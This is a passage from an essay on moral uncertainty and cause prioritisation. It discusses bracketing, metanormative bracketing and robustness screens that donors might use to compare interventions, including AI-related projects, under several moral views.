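They think bracketing favours near-term causes, because we can usually tell what is good for some people alive now and can rarely tell what is good for people in the distant future. In AI, it would favour work that clearly benefits living people. It would still count a catastrophe that killed everyone alive as a harm to them, so it could favour A if a donor were confident that A would lower that risk. The judges were less optimistic that bracketing gives any guidance. DiGiovanni noted that paying for malaria nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and that we can't tell how these effects balance.

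### Moral views that return no verdict

If the argument from unawareness is right, some of a donor's moral views can rank her options and others can't. DiGiovanni's example is someone deciding whether to kick a puppy. The kick might upset a bystander who works on AI safety and lead them to work harder, and nobody can say whether that would be good for the world. Suppose she has a credence of 0.9 in a view that counts all consequences and assigns the kick a range of values from −1,000 to 1,000, and a credence of 0.1 in a view that values the kick at −100 because it goes against her conscience. The average runs from −910 to 890, so expected choiceworthiness doesn't rule out kicking the puppy.

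Metanormative bracketing, which DiGiovanni proposed in 2025, applies top-down bracketing to moral views instead of people. The agent finds the largest groups of views that together favour one option and, if those groups agree, chooses that option. Here the only such group contains the view based on conscience, so she leaves the puppy alone. DiGiovanni thinks the rule probably supports near-term causes, though not in every situation. He thinks that if her friend on an AI company's safety team urgently needs advice, she should give the advice that her long-term views recommend, because thinking about it sacrifices little by near-term standards.

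The result depends on how a person divides her views, as it did for Elena, the engineer deciding whether to leak a design flaw. Her two original views each gave a clear verdict alone but none together, so the rule permitted either act. Once she split them, every largest group with a clear verdict favoured the leak. Impartial Partially objects that a view with no verdict of its own can still affect the result as part of a group, and argues that such a view should be left out.

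A robustness screen needs its own rule for views that give no verdict. Suppose a donor decides that A's score of −20 on the suffering-focused view was too exact, and that it could be anything from −60 to 20. If she screens on only the first three views in the table, whether A passes then depends entirely on how she treats that range.

As first defined, the screen admits only projects with a positive sign on every view, so a project with no sign on even one view fails, as A does. If DiGiovanni is right, no project has a sign on any view that counts the whole future, so no project passes. Keeping the money isn't justified either, because on those views it is no better than spending it.

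She could instead leave out the view that gives no score, and A would pass with 100 on each of the other two. But if the total, suffering-focused and pro-successor views give no score to any intervention, the result depends on the present-people view alone. Under that view, A, B and C pass and D (protections for AI systems) fails because of its score of −5. The screen would then reflect only one of the four moral views it was meant to cover, without any argument that this view is more likely to be true.

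When a moral view implies no verdict on a project, a screen can count that as a pass or as an abstention. The results are the same as long as at least one view implies a verdict. If none does, the first rule passes every project, however reckless, while the second gives no result.

Abstaining and passing both favor projects whose effects are hard to judge. D fails because one view assigns it a small, definite loss, while a project that the same view scored anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000 would face no objection. Supporters could get a project past a view that counts against it by arguing that its effects on that view are impossible to judge. The donor could prevent this by counting a silent view as an objection whenever the bottom of its range falls below some limit, such as −25. A, with a range that reaches −60, would then fail. But she would have to defend the limit, and she has less evidence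 for the bottom of a range than for any other figure.
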